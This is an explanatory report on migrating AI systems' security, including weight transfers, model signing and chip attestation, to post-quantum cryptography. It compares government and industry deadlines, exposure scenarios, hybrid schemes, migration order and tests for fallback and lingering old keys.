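NIST's draft plan would "deprecate" RSA and elliptic-curve keys of 112-bit strength after 2030, meaning owners could keep using them but would accept some risk. It would disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2035 (table reproduced in *NIST's Roadmap*). The 2030 step covers RSA-2048 but not P-256, which Regenscheid (2026), in slides for NIST, still listed at 128 bits in March. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, this schedule would deprecate the sounder algorithm, RSA-2048, first. NIST now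 plans to bring its dates forward.

The 2035 date comes from a presidential memorandum of May 2022, so it predates all the recent reductions in the estimated size of a code-breaking machine. Newer US rules set earlier deadlines for important systems. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, requires civilian agencies to move their most valuable and sensitive systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. It also calls for a rule that would require certain government contractors to comply with NIST's post-quantum standards by the end of 2030. That rule could cover AI companies that sell to the government.

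The 2035 deadline for finishing the whole migration comes from Vought's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a budget office memo issued two days after the order. Matishak and Martin mistakenly attribute the deadline to the order itself. The deadline is somewhat flexible, because the memo lets agencies take account of risk and of which products vendors offer.

According to the law firm Skadden (2026), all Department of War systems must support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 or be phased out, and must use it by the end of 2031. New equipment for national security systems generally has to support the algorithms on the NSA's post-quantum list from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

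The UK's timetable sets deadlines of 2031 for the highest priorities and 2035 for everything else. Computer Weekly's *Google targets 2029 for post-quantum cyber readiness* describes this timetable as in line with NIST's. The EU's roadmap of June 2025 asks member states to start by the end of 2026, protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030, and finish as much of the rest as they can by 2035.

Companies have moved much faster since the December warning. On 29 September, Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) still gave 2029 as the target, the same year as Google's. About nine weeks later, Cloudflare (2026) changed it to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their migrations forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

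Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives the nearest date, 15 March 2027, when Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys and start showing a full-page warning to anyone who visits a site whose certificate depends on one. This deadline has more force than the others because a website that misses it will lose visitors, whereas a company that misses its own target only has to explain the delay.

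| Who set the date | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Google, for Chrome | Websites must stop depending on authorities' P-256 keys | 15 March 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| Cloudflare | Its whole network and all products | 2027 (previously 2029) |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| White House | Key exchange in the most important civilian federal systems | End of 2030 |
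| White House | Signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 |
| Vought | Remaining civilian federal systems | 2035 |
| Skadden, on the Department of War | Support post-quantum algorithms; use them | End of 2030; end of 2031 |
| NIST's draft plan | 112-bit keys deprecated; all RSA and elliptic curves disallowed | After 2030; after 2035 |
| UK | Highest priorities; everything else | 2031; 2035 |
| EU | High-risk uses; as much of the rest as feasible | End of 2030; 2035 |

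The government migration dates are all based on the quantum threat. Only the dates set by Chrome, Cloudflare and the two AI companies take into account what AI models found in 2026.

As an interim step, Chrome's rule moves websites to P-384 or RSA, neither of which would protect against a quantum computer. The rule applies only to public website certificates, so it does not affect the P-256 keys used to sign models, Intel's attestation reports or content credentials.

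### How far the migration has got

Key exchange is well ahead of signatures. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare now use post-quantum key exchange, up from just over 65% in April. This took about four years from 2022, when Cloudflare switched it on for all its customers' websites. At the recent pace of roughly one percentage point a month, the remaining connections would take until early 2029 to switch, and users with the oldest devices may well take longer.

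That figure is weak evidence about AI systems, because it counts people's connections to websites, and most of the progress came from a few browsers that update themselves. It doesn't cover the connections used to copy weights between data centres or to send keys from a key-management system to an enclave. Those could be far ahead of the average or far behind it, so the developer has to measure them itself.

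All the connections in the 73% still use classical certificates to prove the website's identity. The planned replacement is the Merkle Tree Certificate, which lets an authority sign one hash tree covering many websites instead of attaching bulky post-quantum signatures to each certificate. Google expects authorities to offer the new certificates very early in 2027, and GeekRadar reports that Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue them by the end of March.

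Phones are further along than servers in adopting post-quantum signatures for remote attestation, which matters for AI safety. Computer Weekly reported that Google was adding ML-DSA to Android 17 to check the software that starts the phone and to sign remote attestations. Intel has given no date for using ML-DSA to sign the attestation reports from its server processors.

The US government is at a much earlier stage. Vought gives agencies until 2027 to plan and list what they have, then until 2028 to run pilots. NIST's pilot, which covers part of its own systems, is due by the end of 2027. Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI intend to have finished migrating by then.

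There are reasons to doubt the companies' dates. Cloudflare wrote in April that replacing signatures and certificates "will take years, not months", and it now has about thirteen months left. However, it has been preparing since 2019 and writes much of its own software. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to migrate their own systems, but that promise can't cover chips, cloud services and login devices whose makers haven't yet added post-quantum signatures. An assessor who relies on the 2027 date should find out whether it includes these products.

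### Three cases

Whether Mosca's inequality holds depends on the date of the break, so the table below uses three dates: the end of 2027 for a mathematical attack on 256-bit curves, the end of 2030 for an early quantum computer, and the end of 2035 for a later one. The first date is only an illustration, because nobody has a method for forecasting a mathematical attack.

If a developer sends a weight file in December 2026 using X25519 alone, and the weights will be dangerous in the wrong hands for three years, the key exchange must hold until the end of 2029. *Y* is zero because no migration can protect a file that an eavesdropper has already recorded. If the developer keeps sending files this way until the end of 2030, the deadline for federal agencies, the key exchange must hold until the end of 2033.

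Users' software trusts a P-256 root key for signing models. In the fast version of the migration, all users' software rejects this key by the middle of 2027. In the slow version, some users' software still accepts it until the end of 2031, the federal deadline for signatures.

In this example, an AI chip sold in December 2026 signs its reports with P-256, and neither the key nor the algorithm can be changed. A data centre uses the chip for seven years. In a second version of the example, the manufacturer keeps selling the same design until the end of 2029.

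| Case | Old algorithm must hold until | Break at end of 2027 | Break at end of 2030 | Break at end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sent today | End of 2029 | 2 years exposed | 1 year to spare | 6 years to spare |
| Weights sent until end of 2030 | End of 2033 | 6 years exposed | 3 years exposed | 2 years to spare |
| Signing root, fast replacement | Mid-2027 | 6 months to spare | 3½ years to spare | 8½ years to spare |
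| Signing root, slow replacement | End of 2031 | 4 years exposed | 1 year exposed | 4 years to spare |
| Chip sold today | End of 2033 | 6 years exposed | 3 years exposed | 2 years to spare |
| Last chip of the same design | End of 2036 | 9 years exposed | 6 years exposed | 1 year exposed |

If the break came in 2050, all six would be safe.

Weights sent today would be exposed under all three dates if they were still dangerous after ten years. The signing root's safety depends almost entirely on how quickly users' software stops trusting the old key, which the publisher only partly controls.

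The chip is the hardest case because the buyer's choice at purchase determines whether it can be secured later. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency warned some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The last row of the table shows that even if a manufacturer adds post-quantum signatures by 2030, as Intel has promised for its new platforms, vulnerable chips could remain in service after 2035.

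### A quantum computer gives more warning than a mathematical attack

Building a large quantum computer takes years of engineering, and outsiders can follow much of it. Companies announce how many qubits they have, how often those qubits fail, and how long a calculation they can run. Progress may come in jumps, and the leading groups may stop publishing, but forecasters can still roughly estimate the chance that such a computer will exist by a given date.

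An attack that runs on ordinary computers doesn't require new hardware, so *Z* can fall from decades to zero as soon as someone discovers it. Hardware trends don't help predict when that might happen, and surveys of quantum specialists weren't designed to predict it.

Secrecy may not delay others for long either. Anthropic and OpenAI found their undisclosed weaknesses independently, as they had when they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis earlier in the autumn. Two laboratories with similar models can evidently reach similar results within weeks or months of each other, and a third might not disclose what it finds. Because the companies are withholding the dates of discovery, outsiders can't tell how far apart the two discoveries were or how much of their head start defenders have already used.

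New evidence suggests that the faster of these threats is real. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) says that Chrome's rule supports Valsorda's reading of the NSA advisory, a reading he had doubted two days earlier. Hurst founded Google's certificate authority, and he says it chose P-256 because everyone expected a quantum computer to break P-256 and P-384 together. A rule that rejects only P-256 therefore makes sense mainly as a defence against ordinary computers.

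The rule also places a heavy burden on Google, which wrote it. Hurst found that about 23% of unexpired website certificates depend on a certificate authority's P-256 key, and that Google's own authority accounts for about two-thirds of them. He also reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, describes a significant advance in attacks by ordinary computers on at least one widely used public-key system.

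If an attacker may already have a working method, *Z* could be zero, and no migration plan satisfies the inequality. The left-hand side is then more useful as a measure of damage, since it gives the number of years during which an attacker could read something that still matters. For signatures, the equivalent is the number of days until the last verifier stops accepting the old key. An assessor can ask for that number without knowing anything about the date of the break.

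The executive order gives agencies an extra year to migrate signatures, which is reasonable while the only threat is a future quantum computer. But an attacker who had a practical method of breaking P-256 could forge signatures today. A developer that uses 256-bit curves for both key exchange and signatures therefore has no good reason to put off replacing the signatures, even if it can fix the key exchange sooner.

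### Earlier migrations took a decade or more

The hash function SHA-1 is a useful comparison because cryptanalysts found a weakness in it long before anyone could exploit it. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced that they could find collisions, or different inputs with the same hash, with far less work than SHA-1's designers had intended. NIST told federal agencies to stop using it for digital signatures by the end of 2013. Chrome rejected website certificates that used it from January 2017, nearly twelve years after Wang's announcement. Only a month later, researchers published the first actual collision, a pair of files. NIST has set a deadline of the end of 2030 for ending SHA-1's remaining uses.

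Moody and colleagues write that past migrations took more than a decade and that this one will probably take at least as long. They say a new standard usually takes 10 to 20 years to be fully adopted. NIST published the final ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards in August 2024, so full adoption at that pace would come between 2034 and 2044.

By contrast, only 127 days passed between 28 July 2026, when Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, and 2 December, when the US government warned about cryptography in use. The two periods don't measure quite the same thing. The SHA-1 figure shows how long defenders took to respond to a public warning about an algorithm they were already using. HAWK was never in use, and the December weaknesses are in other algorithms, so the 127 days show how fast AI research spread to more important targets rather than how fast one attack improved. Still, the events of 2026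 give little support to a plan that assumes twelve years between the first bad news and a practical attack.

The present migration has some advantages over the one from SHA-1. The replacement algorithms are already in browsers, and large companies can update software much faster than they could in 2005. Chrome announced its rule on P-256 only 102 days before it takes effect. Nearly all the affected certificates will expire before then, according to Hurst, so most websites will make the change at an ordinary renewal.

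That speed is possible because one company controls the software that checks the certificates, and because most authorities have another algorithm ready. Hurst counts 340 affected certificates belonging to eight authorities, six of which already have certificates on a larger curve. Many AI safety measures lack one of these advantages. Sigstore's developers can issue new root keys, but they can't force everyone who downloads models to update the software that checks them. A regulator that verifies chips controls its own software and could reject P-256 immediately, but a chip with a fixed P-256 key would have no other way to authenticate itself.

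## Carrying out the migration and checking that it is done

An organisation has finished migrating only when its systems support the new algorithms and refuse the old ones. A server that prefers ML-KEM may still accept X25519 alone from a client that requests it, and signing a model with ML-DSA doesn't help if users' software would also accept a forged P-256 signature.

### The NSA's six actions

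The NSA's December advisory sets out six actions, which gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, lists in order:

1. Make an inventory of the cryptography in use.
2. Move TLS, the protocol that protects most network connections, to version 1.3 with approved settings.
3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust.
4. Replace or reconfigure certificates and code signing.
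5. Update software and firmware to enable the new algorithms.
6. Decide what to do with systems that nobody can upgrade, and watch the network for weak cryptography that remains.

Some of these steps have to wait for others. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), a commentary from a US think tank, notes that nobody can issue new certificates until the new authority exists. It interprets the NSA's word "immediate" as a call to start work now on budgets, vendors and the inventory, and warns that trying to complete the migration at once would cause outages.

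Key exchange is migrated before signatures because a later migration can't protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded. But if 256-bit curves are already weak, attackers may also be able to forge signatures now, so work on signatures should start while the key exchange migration is still under way.

### Where AI systems need a different order

Equipment that nobody can upgrade comes last on the NSA's list, but a company buying AI chips should consider it from the start, because each order it places now may fix an algorithm for seven years. The NSA published a sheet of questions for vendors in November. Hurst suggests asking a vendor to show how to change the algorithm its device uses to check firmware. If the change would require replacing the board, the company can still buy something else.

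The migration of key exchange should start with the links that carry model weights and the messages that release the weights' decryption keys. Upgrading TLS may not cover the key-release messages, because an enclave often encrypts them separately with its own key pair.

The NSA's list also has no step for preserving old evidence. Evaluation records and model signatures need fresh timestamps, and outsiders need copies of the log roots, before anyone can forge the old signatures. This takes little work and loses its value if done too late, so it should come straight after the inventory. Isolation should start as soon as the inventory finds a device that can't move to the new cryptography.

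| Stage | What to do first | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Weight storage, key release, logins, model signing, chip reports | Every measure has a named algorithm, a key owner and a way to replace both |
| Old evidence | Save log roots outside the company; re-sign model manifests | Outsiders hold copies and the new signatures verify |
| Key exchange | Weight transfers and key release, then evaluation results, then other traffic | Servers refuse clients that offer only old methods |
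| Logins and signing keys | Administrators of the key-management system, then model releases and logs | Every verifier rejects the old signatures |
| Hardware roots | New purchases, then the machines that handle the most dangerous models | The last device with a fixed old key is out of service |
| Isolation | Anything that cannot change, from the day somebody finds it | The device has been replaced |

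Staff who reach servers through SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins, don't need to wait for new hardware. Valsorda recommends moving to OpenSSH 10.6 and using keys that combine ML-DSA with Ed25519.

### What an inventory has to catch

CISA's *Strategy for Migrating to Automated PQC Discovery and Inventory Tools* (2024) shows that the US government wants software to do much of the searching. Such tools help, but a scan can miss the dependencies that matter most. trackr.live's *CNSA 2.0 and the PQC Migration Reality Check for 2026*, a practitioner's blog post, gives several examples:

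- the key exchange that two machines actually agree on, as opposed to the one in their settings
- intermediate certificate authorities that belong to somebody else
- signed files that must remain checkable after 2035
- cryptography built into appliances and hardware security modules
- stored data whose key someone encrypted with RSA years ago

An AI developer could easily miss the last of these, because a scan of the disk would show only that AES-256 protects the weights.

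John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, whom gHale quotes, would also list the algorithms an organisation used in the past and any past theft of encrypted data. For a developer, that means recording which weight files it sent over which links, and under which key exchange. The migration can't protect files already sent, but the developer can use the record to identify which models to treat as possibly stolen if the old key exchange fails.

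A cloud provider may be responsible for much of the work. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to find out what their providers plan to do, according to Otto. Many organisations will be starting from scratch, since the security company Artemis told gHale that 95% of the certificates it sees at its customers are RSA-2048 and none are post-quantum.

### Hybrid or purely post-quantum

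In the most common hybrid, each side sends an X25519 value and an ML-KEM-768 value in the same message. Each exchange produces a secret, and the software derives the encryption key from both. An attacker who recovers only one secret learns nothing useful about the key. ML-KEM adds a little over 2 kilobytes to the start of the connection.

In *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a 2024 thread on NIST's public mailing list, Daniel J. Bernstein and Mike Gardiner disagreed about whether hybrids are wise. Bernstein, a cryptographer who designed Curve25519, argued that adding an elliptic curve makes the exchange no more vulnerable to a quantum computer than the post-quantum part alone, and that clearly recommending hybrids would encourage people to move promptly. Gardiner objected that a hybrid gives attackers a wider target, part of which is known to be vulnerable.

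Bernstein is right about the mathematics, because breaking X25519 doesn't reveal ML-KEM's secret. Gardiner's objection is stronger when applied to the software. Two algorithms need more code, which may contain more mistakes, and somebody will eventually have to remove X25519 in a second migration. But most large systems already run well-tested X25519 code, so the extra risk is small.

A rough calculation shows the benefit of a hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody breaks X25519 while a recording still matters, and a 10% chance that somebody breaks ML-KEM. If the two events are independent, the hybrid has a 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%, chance of failing. They may not be independent, because better AI mathematicians could cause both. Even then, the hybrid's chance of failing can't exceed 10%, the figure for ML-KEM alone.

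The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises users to combine different mathematical foundations and to choose the highest security level that an application can support. The common hybrid follows only the first part of this advice, and if Valsorda is right about Curve25519, its security depends entirely on ML-KEM-768. A developer that controls both ends of a link between data centres can choose a less common hybrid that joins P-384 to ML-KEM-1024. The larger version of ML-KEM adds 864 bytes to each connection, which is negligible compared with a 2-terabyte weight file. In slides on the NSA's post-quantum list, Stern (2026) gives ML-KEM-1024 for key exchange, ML-DSA-87 for signatures, AES-256, and SHA-384 or SHA-512, and expects no major revisions during the transition.

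For public websites and outside partners, the common hybrid is the sensible choice because the other side probably supports it already. Insisting on the stronger one would leave more traffic protected only by X25519.

Signatures benefit less from hybrids unless the verifier requires both parts to be valid. Entrust's *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) recommends hybrid certificates, which pair RSA or an elliptic curve with a post-quantum algorithm. It says that a connection stays secure as long as either algorithm holds, and that the certificates keep working with software that hasn't migrated. These claims can't both be true of the same connection, because software that hasn't migrated checks only the older signature, and an attacker would only have to forge that one.

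### Whether the new algorithms are too young

Schneier worries that algorithms with a short record are more vulnerable to AI cryptanalysis. Two failures in 2022 support this concern. In February, Ward Beullens showed how to recover a private key for the smallest proposed version of Rainbow, a signature scheme, in a weekend on a laptop. Rainbow was then a finalist in NIST's competition. That summer, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of SIKE, a key-exchange scheme, in about an hour. NIST had moved SIKE into another round of review weeks before. Neither attack needed a quantum computer, so anyone who had relied on either scheme alone would have had no protection.

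Age doesn't fully explain these failures, since Rainbow dated from 2005, the year Oded Regev introduced the learning-with-errors problem behind ML-KEM. The two differ mostly in how much scrutiny they have received. Far more researchers have attacked lattices, and AI models began to do so in 2026. That scrutiny is reassuring but not decisive, since two years of expert review missed HAWK's weakness.

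SIKE also shows how to use a new algorithm safely. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested it on real browser connections, always in combination with X25519, an established algorithm. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, those connections were still as secure as they would have been with X25519 alone.

ML-KEM's newness is therefore a reason to use it in a hybrid rather than to wait. An organisation that waits keeps sending messages under a method that a quantum computer will break and that ordinary computers may already threaten. Caution is more justified for signatures, because a sudden lattice break would let attackers forge them, and waiting does not expose recorded messages to later decryption. Adding a second signature that does not rely on lattices addresses the risk of forgery.

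### Lattices alone, or hashes and codes as well

ML-DSA suits anything that signs often, such as a web server or a login device. SLH-DSA is slower and its signatures are larger, but this matters little when a developer releases a model perhaps a few times a month and signs with a root key even less often. For these uses, it is best to sign with both and set verifiers to require both. An organisation that can manage only one should prefer SLH-DSA for its longest-lived roots, unless its customers' rules require ML-DSA, as the NSA's do for general use on classified networks.

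Manufacturers can also sign firmware with LMS, the hash-based scheme that AMD has adopted. Red Sift, a security company, says that NIST standardised LMS and the similar XMSS in 2020, before its other post-quantum signatures, because the ideas behind them were well understood. The signer must keep a record of which one-time keys it has used, and restoring an old backup can erase part of that record. A manufacturer with a dedicated signing room can manage this risk, but a research team probably can't.

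For key exchange, the main alternative to lattices is HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes. These codes let a receiver repair a damaged message, and HQC is secure if nobody can efficiently repair one without the private key. NIST chose HQC in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM and expected to publish the final standard in 2027. Until then, it makes sense to leave room for HQC but not to delay ML-KEM for it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more public-key systems of varied design, even if they are less efficient.

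A developer that moves weights between its own buildings can protect them against a break of ML-KEM without waiting for HQC. Staff can carry a random symmetric key to both sites and mix it into each connection's key, so that an eavesdropper who broke both ML-KEM and the elliptic curve still couldn't decrypt the traffic. The drawback is that somebody has to deliver, guard and replace the shared key.

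### RSA-3072 or P-384 as a stopgap

Hybrid key exchange is widely available, so stopgaps are needed mainly for signatures. The NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for root keys on systems that can't yet use ML-DSA.

P-384 has a higher listed strength than RSA-3072, at 192 bits against 128, and its keys and signatures are smaller. But RSA-3072 rests on a different problem from P-256. If the undisclosed weakness does concern elliptic curves, a better version of the attack would probably work against P-384 before it helped anyone factor large numbers. RSA-3072 is therefore the better choice where size doesn't matter, as with model releases and root keys. The evidence for this is thin, because Tsai quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare as naming RSA alongside elliptic curves after a private briefing. Anyone who takes that warning seriously can sign with both P-384 and RSA-3072 and require both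 signatures to be valid.

Valsorda would even accept RSA-2048 where nothing better is possible, though its listed strength of 112 bits is lower than P-256's. But nobody has publicly given a reason to doubt the 112-bit figure.

Both stopgaps fail against a quantum computer, and temporary measures tend to become permanent. The organisation should therefore set verifiers to stop accepting the stopgap after a fixed date unless someone decides to extend it.

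### Common failures and how to test for them

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Silent fallback to an old key exchange | Logs show connections that used X25519 or P-256 alone | Connect with a test client that offers only old methods; the server should refuse |
| New certificate under an old root | The certificate uses ML-DSA but its issuer's key uses RSA or a curve | Read every certificate in the chain and every root the client trusts |
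| Verifiers that still accept old signatures | Old keys or algorithm names remain in users' settings | Sign a harmless test file with the old key; every kind of client should reject it |
| Key hardware without support | Post-quantum private keys sit in ordinary files | Create, use, back up and restore a key on the production device |
| Implementation bugs | Connections fail now and then, or another library rejects the signatures | Run NIST's published test cases, then submit damaged signatures, which the software should reject |

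Most of these checks involve trying something that should fail, because a test that only confirms that new connections work will also pass on a system that still accepts all the old ones.

Fallback is easy to overlook because nothing stops working. Two machines agree on a method that both support, so they may settle on X25519 if one has an old library or a device between them mishandles the larger first message. AppViewX's product manual, *For Configuration Scan Outcome Analysis*, warns that attackers can also push a client and server down to a weaker protocol if both still allow it. Settings show only what a machine prefers, so checking for fallback requires looking at live traffic. ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, similarly advises against relying on a year-old spreadsheet.

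Logs should record what each connection carried as well as the number of connections, because a high percentage on the hybrid can be misleading. Suppose 9,940 of 10,000 connections between two data centres (99.4%) used the hybrid yesterday, but the other 60 belonged to a nightly backup that copies the weights. The developer would then have left its most important file out of the migration.

The check for old roots has to take place on the clients, because the server's certificates don't show which roots clients still trust. It has to include rarely used clients, such as an evaluator's laptop or a recovery system that someone switches on once a year.

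R Street Institute reports that only 16 post-quantum implementations had certification under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, as of September. A team with a deadline and an old security module that doesn't support ML-DSA may create its ML-DSA key in software and store it in a file, where an ordinary intruder can copy it. For now, an RSA-3072 key kept inside the module is safer.

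New code also introduces new bugs. In late 2023, researchers found that several implementations of Kyber, the forerunner of ML-KEM, leaked information about the private key through the time a division took. Test cases compare outputs and would not have caught this, so an assessor should also ask whether anyone has tested the library for timing leaks and how quickly its maintainers issue fixes. Valsorda puts the migration ahead of all other cryptographic work but adds that bugs that let an attacker run code on a machine might still matter more. Teams shouldn't postpone ordinary security patches to make room for the migration.

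For devices that can't be upgraded, Forrester's *Bringing Crypto Agility And PQC Visibility To The Network With NAV* describes network rules that let systems communicate only if they meet post-quantum requirements. An old chip can sit behind a newer gateway that handles the hybrid connection for it. The link between the chip and the gateway is still weak, so it should be a short cable in a locked room.

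### What still protects the system when an algorithm fails

Access limits come first because they work whatever the attacker has broken. An attacker can do much less with a forged login if the key-management system accepts requests from only a few machines and a second person has to approve each request without relying on the same algorithm, for instance by turning a key in the room. Locks and guards matter most around the machines that hold decrypted weights and the devices that hold root keys. Independent records protect evidence in a similar way. If an evaluator, a regulator and the developer each keep the fingerprints of the tested model on paper or on offline disks, a forged statement will not match any of their records.

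Crypto-agility also needs spare capacity. The NSA asks buyers to make sure systems have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms, since a device with room for only a 72-byte signature can't hold a much larger one later. Control Institute's *Post-Quantum Crypto*, a compliance blog's response to the lattice papers, recommends setting review triggers in advance and testing algorithm replacement. A good trigger is specific, such as a paper that makes Anthropic's lattice attack less dependent on rank, or a NIST decision to retire P-256.

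An organisation can rehearse to find out whether it could act on such a trigger. On an agreed morning, staff treat ML-DSA as broken. They have to issue a model release under another algorithm, remove the old key from every verifier and find out which machines still accept it. The time until the last machine stops accepting the old key shows how long the organisation would be exposed if ML-DSA were actually broken. The first rehearsal usually uncovers a mundane problem, such as a root key that needs two people to unlock it when one of them has left the company.
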